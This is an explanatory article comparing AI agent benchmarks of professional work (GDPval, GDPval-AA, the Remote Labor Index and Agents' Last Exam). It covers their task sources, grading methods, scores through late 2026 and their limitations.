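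The formula counts every loss as work the professional must redo from scratch, which understates the savings because many losing deliverables are acceptable. It also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses. In medicine or law, one such mistake could outweigh the savings from hundreds of tasks.

### From 48% to 85%

The win-or-tie rate rose quickly after the launch. Altman reported about 70% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives higher rates for most of the models that followed in the first half of 2026.

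| Model | Win-or-tie rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | about 70% | Blockchain.News |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | OpenAI |

GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.5, scored only 82.3%. Either the extra computation didn't help on these tasks or the test could no longer distinguish between models this close in ability.

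The 84.9% appears to be the last win-or-tie rate that OpenAI published for a new flagship model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), from July, gives ratings from GDPval-AA instead. The evaluation tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, include Agents' Last Exam but no version of GDPval. The strongest models of December 2026 therefore have no current win-or-tie rate. Patwardhan and colleagues had written that the measure has no upper limit because stronger models could replace the human work as the standard of comparison, and Artificial Analysis has done something similar.

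### GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA uses the 220 public tasks but compares the models with each other. Every model runs in Stirrup, Artificial Analysis's open-source harness, which gives it a virtual computer and tools to run commands, search the web, read web pages and view images. According to Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the model has up to 250 turns, each made up of one message and any actions that go with it. When its memory is 70% full, it summarises its progress and continues from the summary. At the end, it submits its files or gives up and explains why.

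LLMs, not people, grade the results. For each comparison, the system picks one of three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5, and shows it the brief, the reference files and two anonymous submissions. The judge gets documents as both text and images, so it can see the layout. Tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini. The first version used only Gemini 3 Pro as a judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

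A statistical model turns the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to rank players. On the usual Elo scale, the difference between two ratings gives the chance that A beats B:

Chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had a rating of 1748 and GPT-5.5 had 1494. The 254-point gap means that judges should prefer Sol's work about 81% of the time. Only the gap matters, so ratings of 2748 and 2494 would imply the same percentage. Ratings have no maximum and can't be converted into a share of tasks completed. If every model on the list improved by the same amount, no rating would change.

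The scale also changes when Artificial Analysis revises the test. It listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 in early June 2026, but OpenAI's July release lists the model at 1600 on version 2. The score fell because version 2 set the score for human professionals' work at 1000 and introduced the panel of judges.

That human rating allows a rough comparison with OpenAI's own figures. By the Elo formula, GPT-5.5 should beat a professional about 94% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 962, about 45% of the time. OpenAI's win-or-tie rates were 84.9% and 67.3%. GDPval-AA counts a tie as half a win, but this would fully explain Gemini's lower figure only if about 45% of its comparisons were ties. It can't explain why GPT-5.5 does better on GDPval-AA than in OpenAI's figures. The different harnesses and judges probably account for much of the remaining difference.

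Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI at work, objected that the benchmark relied on AI judges and that the basis of the human rating was unclear. GDPval-AA was then the largest component of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models. The company has since removed it from the ranking. Version 2.1 no longer uses human work to set the scale and instead fixes one AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600.

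In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Claude Fable 5.2 had 1830. The margins of error are about 25 points either way, so the order at the top is uncertain.

No OpenAI model ranked in the top fifteen. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it scored about 45 points lower on GDPval tasks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 90 points higher on the firm's test of longer business projects. Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. It may have scored lower because it stopped polishing its work earlier. This would fit its results on the longer projects, where its analysis improved but its presentation got worse.

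### Criticisms and OpenAI's stated limits

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to GDPval, which is that its tasks are precisely specified and the agent has one attempt at each. Occupational experts judged 89% of the public briefs to be about as clear and detailed as real instructions, which partly answers the objection. But a task with a realistic brief can still leave out the hardest part of a job, such as finding out what the client wants, noticing that the request is mistaken or revising a draft after criticism. The experiment with shorter briefs suggests that agents would score lower if they had to do more of this.

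The tasks also leave out work that depends on proprietary software, personal data, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication between people. Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that OpenAI admits GDPval covers a very limited number of the tasks in people's real jobs. A high score on lawyers' tasks, for instance, is little evidence that a model can negotiate or advise a worried client. Agents' Last Exam tests agents on some of the specialist software that GDPval omits.

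Grading by preference captures qualities that are hard to turn into rules, such as whether a stage plot is easy to read. But graders only have to say which version is better, not whether either is good enough to use. The professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time, so the result also depends a good deal on who does the grading.

Another problem is that developers have had the 220 public briefs since September 2025 and could train their models on them or on close imitations. The other 1,100 tasks would be a useful check, but OpenAI's headline results and GDPval-AA both use the public ones. GDPval-AA also keeps the original briefs, so an agent with 250 turns and web access still can't ask questions about the task, such as where the band wants its drums.

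## October 2025: the Remote Labor Index uses paid freelance projects

For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected projects that freelancers had already finished, mostly for paying clients. GDPval's tasks were written for the benchmark by professionals who drew on their own jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best agent did 2.5% of the freelance projects at least as well as the freelancer. By November 2026, the best rate was 41.3%.

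### Buying finished work

Upwork sorts freelance jobs into 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues dropped those that don't suit a benchmark and advertised a job in each of the remaining 43. They recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork. The freelancers supplied samples of past work and received $15 to $200 for each project, with an average of $41.

The team collected 550 projects from them and kept 207. It rejected some because the work required contact with other people, and others because graders couldn't have viewed the files. It added 33 projects that their authors had published online, and seven that it bought or commissioned in fields outside Upwork's list. A last round of checks left 240 projects in 23 categories.

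Each project has a brief, a folder of input files and the freelancer's deliverable. The freelancer supplied all three and reported the hours worked and the price. The team kept the client's wording where it could, but blurred faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones. It published ten projects and keeps the other 230 private so that developers can't train on them.

The Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, teamwork and tutoring. It also excludes search engine optimisation, because the results take months to appear, and most legal work, for privacy reasons. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. Leaving them out makes sense for a test meant to track progress, but it makes 2.5% too low an estimate of the share of all Upwork projects that AI could do in 2025.

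### One project: redesigning an apartment

In one of the public projects, a client wants three designs for an existing bathroom and six ways to furnish the apartment. The input files include a scan of the floor plan from the property register, a close-up of the bathroom, photographs and some extra measurements. The brief identifies each numbered room.

For each bathroom design, the client wants at least three realistic images, one of them from above, plus a sheet of material samples and pictures of the wall finishes. The client also wants the 3D model used to make the images, in a format that other programs can open. The toilet must be wall-mounted in a marked place.

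For the apartment, the freelancer has to draw six furnished floor plans and choose one. They then draw four more plans for the chosen layout, showing the lighting, the toilet installation, the electrical outlets and the floor finishes. They also have to make a clean computer drawing of the original floor plan. The original is in metres, but the furniture plans have to be in feet and inches.

The complete deliverable therefore has at least nine images and eleven plans, and they all have to agree with one another. If the traced plan has a wall in the wrong place, the furniture plans will probably have the same mistake. The freelancer reported 22 hours of work, and the project is the most expensive of the ten public ones, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

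### Video and 3D models instead of office documents

The largest categories include video and animation, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. Music composition makes up about 6% of the projects. 新智元 counts 72 file types among the deliverables, whereas GDPval's are mostly text and office documents.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals write them, based on their own jobs | Freelancers sell finished projects |
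| Number of tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Human time, median | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Human time, mean | 6.7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Price, median | $175 | $200 |
| Price, mean | $361 | $633 |
| Typical deliverables | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Videos, audio, images, 3D models, technical drawings |

GDPval's times and prices are for its public tasks. The Remote Labor Index's means are far above its medians because a few projects are very large, up to 450 hours and $22,500. The projects total over 6,000 hours of work and $143,991.

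The average project takes more than four times as long as a GDPval task but costs less than twice as much. Freelancers earned roughly $22 an hour, while GDPval's estimates, which use US wages, come to about $54 an hour. The longer hours don't mean the projects are worth much more to a client. Brand and Burnham suggest that the projects take so long because multimedia work involves many fiddly details. One freelancer spent 60 hours on a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five short animations of it, and another spent 30 hours arranging *Singing in the Rain* for a particular set of instruments.

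The hours are the freelancers' own estimates, often rounded, and 16% of the projects have none. The estimates rise with the price, as expected if they are accurate. Mazeika and colleagues also compared them with 275 jobs by a random sample of 60 Upwork freelancers and found a similar average.

Both selection rules favour multimedia. Graders must be able to judge a deliverable by viewing or listening to it in a web browser, which excludes desktop software. The ban on categories such as content writing, recruitment and customer service also removes much ordinary office work, so the index tests little of an agent's skill with spreadsheets.

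### Would a reasonable client accept the work?

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes but found that a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional. They now ask evaluators for one overall judgment. The evaluator reads the brief, looks through the input files and the human's deliverable, and then gives the AI's deliverable one of three ratings, with a written reason:

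1. It satisfies the brief less well than the human's work or is much worse in quality, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the human's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The same as 2, and its overall quality is higher than that of the human's work.

Three evaluators rate each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects with a rating of 2 or 3. If the freelancer left out something minor, evaluators must forgive the same omission in the AI's version. They can stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. In the first round they took 11.4 minutes on average, with a limit of about 20.

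Unlike GDPval's graders, the evaluators know which deliverable is the human's. Their training also covers common faults of AI work. This helps them spot problems such as garbled text in an image, but it could also make them stricter with the AI.

Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. But almost all the deliverables were failures, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of them would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore little evidence of how reliably people recognise a success.

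The team's audits are better evidence. Its members checked every deliverable that evaluators had accepted. Two of them also graded a random sample of 50 and found no case in which evaluators had wrongly preferred the human's work. But with a sample that small, as many as 5.8% of rejections could still have been mistakes, which would put the best agent's true rate at about 8% instead of 2.5%.

A second measure, an Elo rating, shows progress among agents that fail most projects. Evaluators compare two AI deliverables, with the human's as a reference, and decide which is closer to something a client would accept or, if both are acceptable, which is better. The rating also uses the comparisons with human work, which has a fixed rating of 1,000. In October 2025 the agents' ratings ranged from 411 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 509 for Manus, a commercial agent. Evaluators agreed less often on the comparisons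 between agents, 56.9% of the time, although they rarely picked opposite winners.

### The first results

Manus completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7%, ChatGPT agent 1.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%, or two projects. The six that Manus completed were worth $1,720 in total, 1.2% of the value of the whole set, so they were cheaper than average.

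Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' reasons from about 400 evaluations. A deliverable could have several kinds of fault:

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% | A file in the wrong format |
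| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

Between 36% and 53% of the deliverables were incomplete or unusable, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The agents could have caught many of these faults by opening their own files. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found that agents often failed because they couldn't check and correct their work, especially in architecture and games.

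The agents did best on audio, images, reports and code for charts. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and joined voice-overs to intro and outro music. Manus produced two Halloween advertisements for Facebook from a client's recipe photos. In several of these projects, a specialised image or audio model could do most of the work in one step.

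### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores improved slowly at first. Claude Opus 4.6 held the record in February 2026 with 4.2%. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added results for three newer models, and Claude Fable 5 nearly quadrupled the record.

Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%. It covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators had results for the rest, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. 新智元 reported that the missing 22 were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard now lists the score as 15.8%. The two percentages match 35 of 218 projects and 38 of 240, so Fable 5 probably completed three of the missing 22.

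The latest jump came with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, has a table of results for four models.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects completed | 95% range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1–5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 2–8% | Scale AI |
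| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 4–10% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5–13% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 12–21% | Center for AI Safety |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | 14–23% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | 16–26% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 16–27% | Anthropic |
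| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35–48% | Anthropic |

The number of completed projects follows from the percentages, on the assumption that each agent did all 240.

Scale AI gives no margin of error for the automation rate, but the usual formula for a percentage gives a good idea of it:

Margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the automation rate and n is the number of projects. For Fable 5.2, p is 0.413 and n is 240, so the margin is about 6 percentage points either way. The ranges in the table come from Wilson's method, a version of this formula that works better for low rates. They show how much a score might change with a different set of similar projects, but they don't account for evaluators' mistakes.

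Opus 5.5 and Astra differ by one project, which is too small a gap to show which is better. The October 2025 ranking was no more certain, since only four projects separated the first agent from the last. Fable 5.2's lead of 48 projects is far too large to be due to chance.

### What changed between the first runs and the latest

The projects seem to be the same. All four of Anthropic's percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, and Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page still listed 240 projects in 23 fields in November 2026. According to Scale AI's leaderboard, the scores are based on the 230 private projects, but a score of 6.25% is possible with 240 projects and not with 230, so the ten public projects appear to count too. An agent that had memorised all ten would gain only about four percentage points.

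The harness changed a great deal. In 2025, agents ran in Scale AI's own harness, where they had an hour per project by default and could never spend more than $30. For the July 2026 runs, the Center for AI Safety used Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's, and added a tool for operating desktop programs with a mouse and keyboard. Agents worked on a virtual Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D models and Audacity for sound. They had up to 24 hours and could use a powerful graphics processor.

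The researchers also added a second agent as a critic, which opens the deliverable, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work until the critic approves it or the spending limit is reached. This addresses the failures of 2025, when agents submitted broken files without looking at them.

No older model has a published score in the July set-up, so the harness's exact share of the increase is unknown. Better models clearly contributed. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 with the same tools, although its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because its text costs more. Half of the projects cost the original client $200 or less, so an agent that spent the whole $150 would save most of those clients little.

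Anthropic's table for the November runs doesn't list the evaluators or the harness. Scale AI's staff run the benchmark's manual grading and invite requests to have models evaluated, so they may well have graded these runs. Anthropic states that Fable 5.2 ran at "high" effort; on one of the coding tests in the same table, it ran at "xhigh".

A more lenient method probably wouldn't explain the jump by itself. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% in the same table, only five projects more than Fable 5 in July. If Anthropic used the same method for all four results, any leniency should have raised Fable 5.1's score too.

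AI judges are still poor at grading this work, so it matters who does it. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opened the deliverables in real programs, and adjusted it until its results for four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. The judge then ranked the models almost correctly but greatly overstated how much the new ones could do, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% instead of 6.3% and Opus 4.8 18.8% instead of 8.3%.

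In the apartment project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, made with an image generator, that could mislead a judge. Its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open and inspect the model to notice these flaws, and agents are still weak at using 3D software.

### Objections

Brand and Burnham object that each project is a single exchange, as in GDPval. In the first runs, the agent also had instructions not to ask questions. But they consider the tidy set-up more realistic for freelancing than for office work, because a freelancer usually knows little about the client's business.

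They also criticise the first harness for lacking much of the software the projects needed. Photoshop and Fusion 360, which designers commonly use, don't run on Linux. Agents in the command-line harness had to rely on a video generator that often garbled text. The benchmark's makers told them they had since installed more programs and greatly extended the time limit. With these improvements, Claude Opus 4.5 still completed only 3.8% of the projects, so poor tools were not the only cause of the low scores in 2025.

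It is also uncertain how well evaluators can stand in for a client. Brand and Burnham wonder whether evaluators think like a customer with money at stake or judge by appearances. Mazeika and colleagues trained them with videos and written guidance on the client's point of view, which helps, but an evaluator who spends 11 minutes on an architect's drawings may still miss an error that a builder would find on site. Such oversights matter more at 41% than they did when most deliverables had glaring faults. Mazeika and colleagues predicted that as the work improved, agreement would fall and evaluation would take longer.

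The benchmark's name suggests broader coverage than its 240 projects provide. Brand and Burnham point out that there is far more remote labour than the index represents, and Mazeika and colleagues accept that an agent with a perfect score could still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out. The 41.3% figure also depends on the mix of projects, and a set with more writing and less animation would probably have given a higher figure in 2025.

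Longer projects are no harder for agents in this benchmark, so a client can't assume that small jobs are safer to give them. The Center for AI Safety's examples include music transcription, which a skilled person can do quickly but agents still can't do, and digital art, which takes a person hours but agents can finish in minutes.

A high score doesn't mean a model will do well in every workplace either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that the institute expects of its employees.

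## June 2026: where the tasks of Agents' Last Exam come from

The Remote Labor Index can only include work that freelancers sell on Upwork, which leaves out most of the work that companies give to their own specialists. Agents' Last Exam (ALE) also starts largely from finished projects, but its builders first listed 55 fields of professional computer work, then looked for experts in each.

### The team and its aim

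A team at UC Berkeley's Center for Responsible and Decentralized Intelligence (Berkeley RDI) built ALE with more than 250 outside experts. Snorkel AI, the Tianqiao & Chrissy Chen Institute and UniPat AI funded the work, and Snorkel AI also contributed staff.

The project's mailing list, Berkeley RDI's *agenthle-news*, still uses the benchmark's older name, Agent-HLE, after Humanity's Last Exam. In a talk that Snorkel AI published in June 2026, two of the builders, Yiyou Sun and Xinyang Han, said they regretted the borrowed name. They would have preferred "Agent's First Exam", because they see ALE as the first real attempt to test the work that experts do. That overstates its novelty, since GDPval and the Remote Labor Index had been out for more than half a year.

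Sun and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks each lacked realism, breadth or automatic grading. Short computer exercises and tasks set in invented companies are less realistic than paid projects, most agent tests cover only a few fields, and GDPval and the Remote Labor Index need people to grade the work. ALE is an attempt to combine all three.

In the talk, Sun and Han said that agent benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which make up about 7% of US jobs. They conceded that much of the other 93% is physical work. Their main example of a neglected field was manufacturing. One workflow there involves turning a flat blueprint into a 3D model, simulating how a plastic phone case might fail under heat, and generating the path of the cutting tool. They said earlier benchmarks left out manufacturing completely, but GDPval includes five manufacturing occupations, though it excludes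 tasks that need the specialist software for this kind of work.

### From 1,016 occupations to 55 fields

The list of fields starts from SOC 2018, which has 867 detailed occupations, and from O*NET, which splits some of them further.

| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| Take every occupation entry in O*NET | 1,016 entries |
| Screen the entries with a language model and merge variants of the same occupation | 117 occupation codes |
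| Group codes that involve similar work | 51 subdomains |
| Add fields that are too new for SOC 2018 | 55 subdomains |
| Sort the subdomains into broader groups | 13 domains |

For the screening, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, one occupation at a time, with its title, description, tasks, work activities and examples of the software used in it. The model classified each occupation as inside or outside ALE's scope, which has three conditions: people can produce the main output at a computer, the work depends on expertise, and someone can check the result objectively.

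The third condition could exclude occupations whose results are a matter of taste or judgment before anyone counted fields. ALE's coverage of 55 out of 55 fields therefore means all fields with checkable results, which is less than all professional computer work.

The model kept about one in seven occupations. OpenAI's screening for GDPval was more detailed because it assessed individual tasks, while the model for Agents' Last Exam assessed each occupation as a whole.

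The team then grouped the 117 codes by field, method and type of output. Experts and a language model helped settle borderline cases. One code can belong to several subdomains if the occupation includes separate kinds of work. The four extra subdomains come from research plans by bodies such as the US National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. The team also used these plans to widen seven existing subdomains.

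To guide the collection of tasks, the team described how work normally proceeds in each subdomain. In manufacturing, for example, process planners choose the machines for a part, programmers generate the tool paths and test them in a simulation, industrial engineers balance the production line, and quality engineers write the inspection plan. If a part comes out the wrong size, the inspection record helps the engineers find the step to correct. Such a description helps a reviewer tell whether a proposed task has realistic inputs and a deliverable that the next person could use.

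Nobody else sorts work in quite the way ALE does. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* uses O*NET's official job families, which makes its results easier to compare with other labour research. ALE's subdomains are more specific, and separate robotics from the rest of manufacturing, for instance. But they have no economic weights, so ALE's coverage count treats protein design as equal to any field of business, however many people work in each. GDPval, by contrast, picked the occupations with the highest total pay in each sector.

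### Five stages from a project to a task

A project becomes an ALE task in five stages:

1. An advisory committee helps the team find specialists who do complex computer work in each field.
2. The specialist uploads a past project that took days or weeks. AI tools on the submission website help complete five parts: a description, the input files, the software, the expected deliverable and the rules for grading it.
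3. Reviewers give a verdict like those at an academic conference, from major revision to strong accept. If they ask for changes, the specialist edits the proposal and submits it again.
4. Engineers set up a virtual machine with the files and software, write the grading code and do a trial run. If something is missing, an automatic email returns the task to the specialist.
5. A committee of experts checks that the reference output is correct, that the grading is neither too strict nor too lenient, and that the brief contains enough information to finish the work.

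Sun and Han told Snorkel AI's audience that they had renamed the first review's "reject" verdict "major revision" so as not to discourage contributors. An AI-assisted filter screens out weak proposals before engineers read them. At the final check, Sun and colleagues reject tasks if the only proposed way to grade them is to ask a language model whether the result looks right, and the team then redesigns or drops these tasks. Once a task passes, the team runs leading agents on it to calibrate its difficulty before release, according to Snorkel AI's guide for contributors.

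A proposed task must meet three criteria: it must match professional practice, including the choice of software; it must be a whole piece of work; and its result must be checkable with a program or a clear marking scheme. As an example of the right software, Sun and colleagues write that architects would use SolidWorks or Rhino, rather than AutoCAD, to turn a blueprint into a 3D model. Architects might dispute this, since SolidWorks is mainly used to design machine parts.

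Agents' Last Exam uses examples from film editing to show what counts as a whole piece of work. Applying a colour filter to a clip is too small because it is a single edit. Moving a running cheetah from one video into another is suitable because the editor has to track the animal's movement, cut it out frame by frame, place it in the new scene and match the colours, and a mistake in one step affects the next.

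Two game tasks illustrate the third criterion. The proposal to design a role-playing game with monsters fails it, because thousands of very different games would fit the request and no program can tell whether one of them is right. In the accepted task, the agent must rebuild an existing game, *mota.exe*, in the game-making program RPG Maker XP. The grader can then play both games with identical inputs and compare the maps, the characters' attributes and the events.

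### 960 workflows and 1,490 instances

ALE has 960 workflows and 1,490 task instances. A workflow is a type of job, such as generating tool paths for a cutting machine. An instance is one case of that job with its own files, such as generating the path for one metal part. The tool-path workflow has 18 instances, all graded by the same code.

| | Instances |
|---|---|
| **By origin** | |
| External submissions | 960 |
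| Commissioned tasks | 530 |
| **By status** | |
| Public | 150 |
| Private | 1,017 |
| Unverified | 323 |
| **Total** | **1,490** |

The number 960 appears twice, once as the count of workflows and once as the count of instances that outside experts submitted. This may be a coincidence, or Sun and colleagues may have mixed up the two counts.

The 323 unverified instances (22%) had not yet gone through quality control. That left 1,167 finished instances, so the figure of 1,500 tasks in much of the project's publicity is premature. The number of workflows indicates variety better than the number of instances, because an agent that can write one tool path has a good chance of writing the other 17.

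Other counts vary slightly too. Sun and colleagues give the public set 150 tasks in one place and 152 in another, and a later page by Snorkel AI lists 147. The reported number of experts is either 250 or 300. These differences make it hard to tell which version of the test a score refers to, though none would change a conclusion about the benchmark.

In July 2026, Berkeley RDI announced a second phase of task collection in *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), with a target of 5,000 tasks by the end of the year. It offered contributors co-authorship of the resulting paper.

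### Private tasks and rotation

To stop developers from training their models on the test, the team keeps about 90% of ALE's instances out of public view.

The public tasks are partly protected too. Anyone can download the briefs and input files, but people must request the reference outputs through a form. According to Agents Last Exam's *Reference (Ground-Truth) Data*, a team member approves each request, and people who misuse the files can lose their access and their place on the leaderboard.

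The team also plans to rotate the tasks, every six months according to Sun and Han, by making some private tasks public to replace older ones. A model trained on the current set would see its score fall when the next set arrived. But scores from before and after a rotation are not directly comparable unless someone reruns the older models on the new tasks.

The private pool helps only if agents are tested on it. ALE's leaderboard scores come from the public tasks, as GDPval's usually do, whereas 230 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects are private. But Sun and colleagues ran one agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, on the full pool. Its pass rates by group of fields on the full pool and on the public tasks had a correlation of 0.89 (the maximum is 1), so it was good and bad at roughly the same fields in both sets. Its overall pass rate was higher on the full pool because the public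 set contains all of the hardest tasks.

Developers can also use this comparison to look for contamination. If a new model did much better on the public tasks than the correlation predicts, training on those tasks would be a likely reason. A single result for a model from early 2026 can't rule out contamination in later models.

Sun and Han mentioned another possible leak. Their team gives each AI company full records of its agents' runs so that the company can diagnose failures. Records from public tasks reveal little new, but records from private tasks would show the company what those tasks look like.

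### Realism and breadth compared

The four benchmarks differ most in whether anyone needed the work before it became a test.

| | TheAgentCompany | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Researchers invented them for a simulated firm | Professionals wrote them, based on their own jobs | Freelancers sold finished projects, mostly done for clients | Experts submitted past projects; the team commissioned others |
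| Working environment | Copy of a small company's internal websites | Input files and general tools | Input files; since July 2026 also desktop programs | Virtual machine with the field's own software |
| Colleagues to ask | 17, simulated | None | None | None |
| Tasks (public) | 175 (175) | 1,320 (220) | 240 (10) | 1,490 (150) |
| Range by its own categories | 7 job groups in one firm | 44 occupations in 9 sectors | 23 Upwork categories | 55 subdomains in 13 domains |
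| ALE subdomains covered | Not listed | 16 | 14 | 55 |
| Usual time for a person | Not measured | 5 hours (median) | 11.5 hours (median) | Hours to weeks (builders' estimate) |

The Remote Labor Index has the best evidence that its tasks are real, because most of its projects had a client, a price and a deliverable that the client received. Submissions to Agents' Last Exam also come from real projects, but engineers and reviewers adapt them. Its estimate that the work takes hours to weeks seems to describe the original projects rather than the adapted tasks.

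ALE's software is the most realistic. Its agents work in programs such as Moldex3D for moulding, Dorico for sheet music and MicroDicom for medical images, and about a third of the public tasks are meant mainly for graphical programs. *Work Agents* classes ALE as a test of workflows, and GDPval and the Remote Labor Index as tests of finished products. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because ALE usually grades only the output. Sun and Han described agents that ignored the 3D brain viewer in a biology task, went straight to the data files and still passed.

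### How far the breadth claims hold

The row of ALE subdomains comes from a model-assisted mapping by Sun and colleagues, which favours their own list of fields. They report that 16 earlier benchmarks together do not cover 13 of the 55 subdomains. Their comparison table omits TheAgentCompany, although it simulates the kind of office work they accuse the field of neglecting.

If OpenAI matched ALE's tasks with GDPval's 44 occupations, it would probably find gaps too, perhaps for concierges or wholesale sales representatives. The numbers do support the weaker claim that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index each cover less than a third of the fields on a reasonable list of computer work, and that neither has much of the engineering and scientific work that makes up a large part of ALE.

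The same table also compares sizes unfairly. It lists about 200 tasks for GDPval, counting only the public ones, and about 1,500 for ALE, counting all of them. GDPval has 1,320 tasks in total, more than ALE's 1,167 finished tasks. It also has more public tasks, 220 compared with ALE's 150.

Berkeley RDI's mailing list page makes the stronger claim that ALE covers over 90% of non-physical industry workflows. Nobody has a list of all such workflows, so this percentage has no clear meaning. ALE has at least one task in every field chosen for it, but that doesn't show that it covers 90% of workflows.

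Full-Spectrum, a part of the public set, has only one task for each of the 55 subdomains. (A July newsletter from Berkeley RDI gave the number of subdomains as 40 in one comparison and 55 elsewhere; 40 is probably out of date.) An agent that can do half of the work in a subdomain has a 50% chance of passing a single task chosen from it at random. An agent would have to pass 29 randomly chosen tasks in a row to show with 95% confidence that it can do at least 90% of the work, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

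ALE's whole collection averages 27 instances per subdomain, and many of those instances share a workflow. The private pool could therefore support rough conclusions about the larger fields, and 5,000 tasks would support better ones. The public set is broad enough to compare agents overall, but it can't show that an agent is ready for a particular profession.

### Professors and practitioners

Sun and colleagues describe the members of their advisory committee as leading industry professionals and expert practitioners. Thirteen of the 15 work at universities or research institutes, including five at Berkeley. The other two are from the software companies HubSpot and nTop.

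The longer list of contributors is similar. About two thirds of the 118 affiliations are universities, and two are high schools. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and PIMCO all appear, but with only five people between them. The list includes no law or accounting firms, though dozens of people describe themselves as independent, and some of them may well practise in those fields.

Academics are the right experts for much of ALE. One public task, for example, involves calculating how silicon absorbs light, which some physicists do for a living. But academics are less suitable for fields where most practitioners work outside universities. In ALE's radiology example, the agent looks at nine chest X-rays and chooses between two readers' markings on each. Researchers do this to prepare data for a medical study or an AI model, but hospital radiologists spend little time on it.

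The reward may contribute to this imbalance, because co-authorship of a scientific paper matters much more to a doctoral student than to a tax accountant. GDPval recruited experienced professionals, and the Remote Labor Index paid freelancers for their files. Both probably reached more people who make their living from the kind of work they submitted.

### When a task has to suit a script

Rebuilding the role-playing game is easy to grade, but it is a different job from the one in the rejected proposal. A game designer's hardest decisions are about the story, the rules and what players will enjoy. In ALE's version, the original designer has already made them, and the agent has to copy them accurately. Snorkel AI's guide for contributors rules out open-ended work with an unlimited number of valid results.

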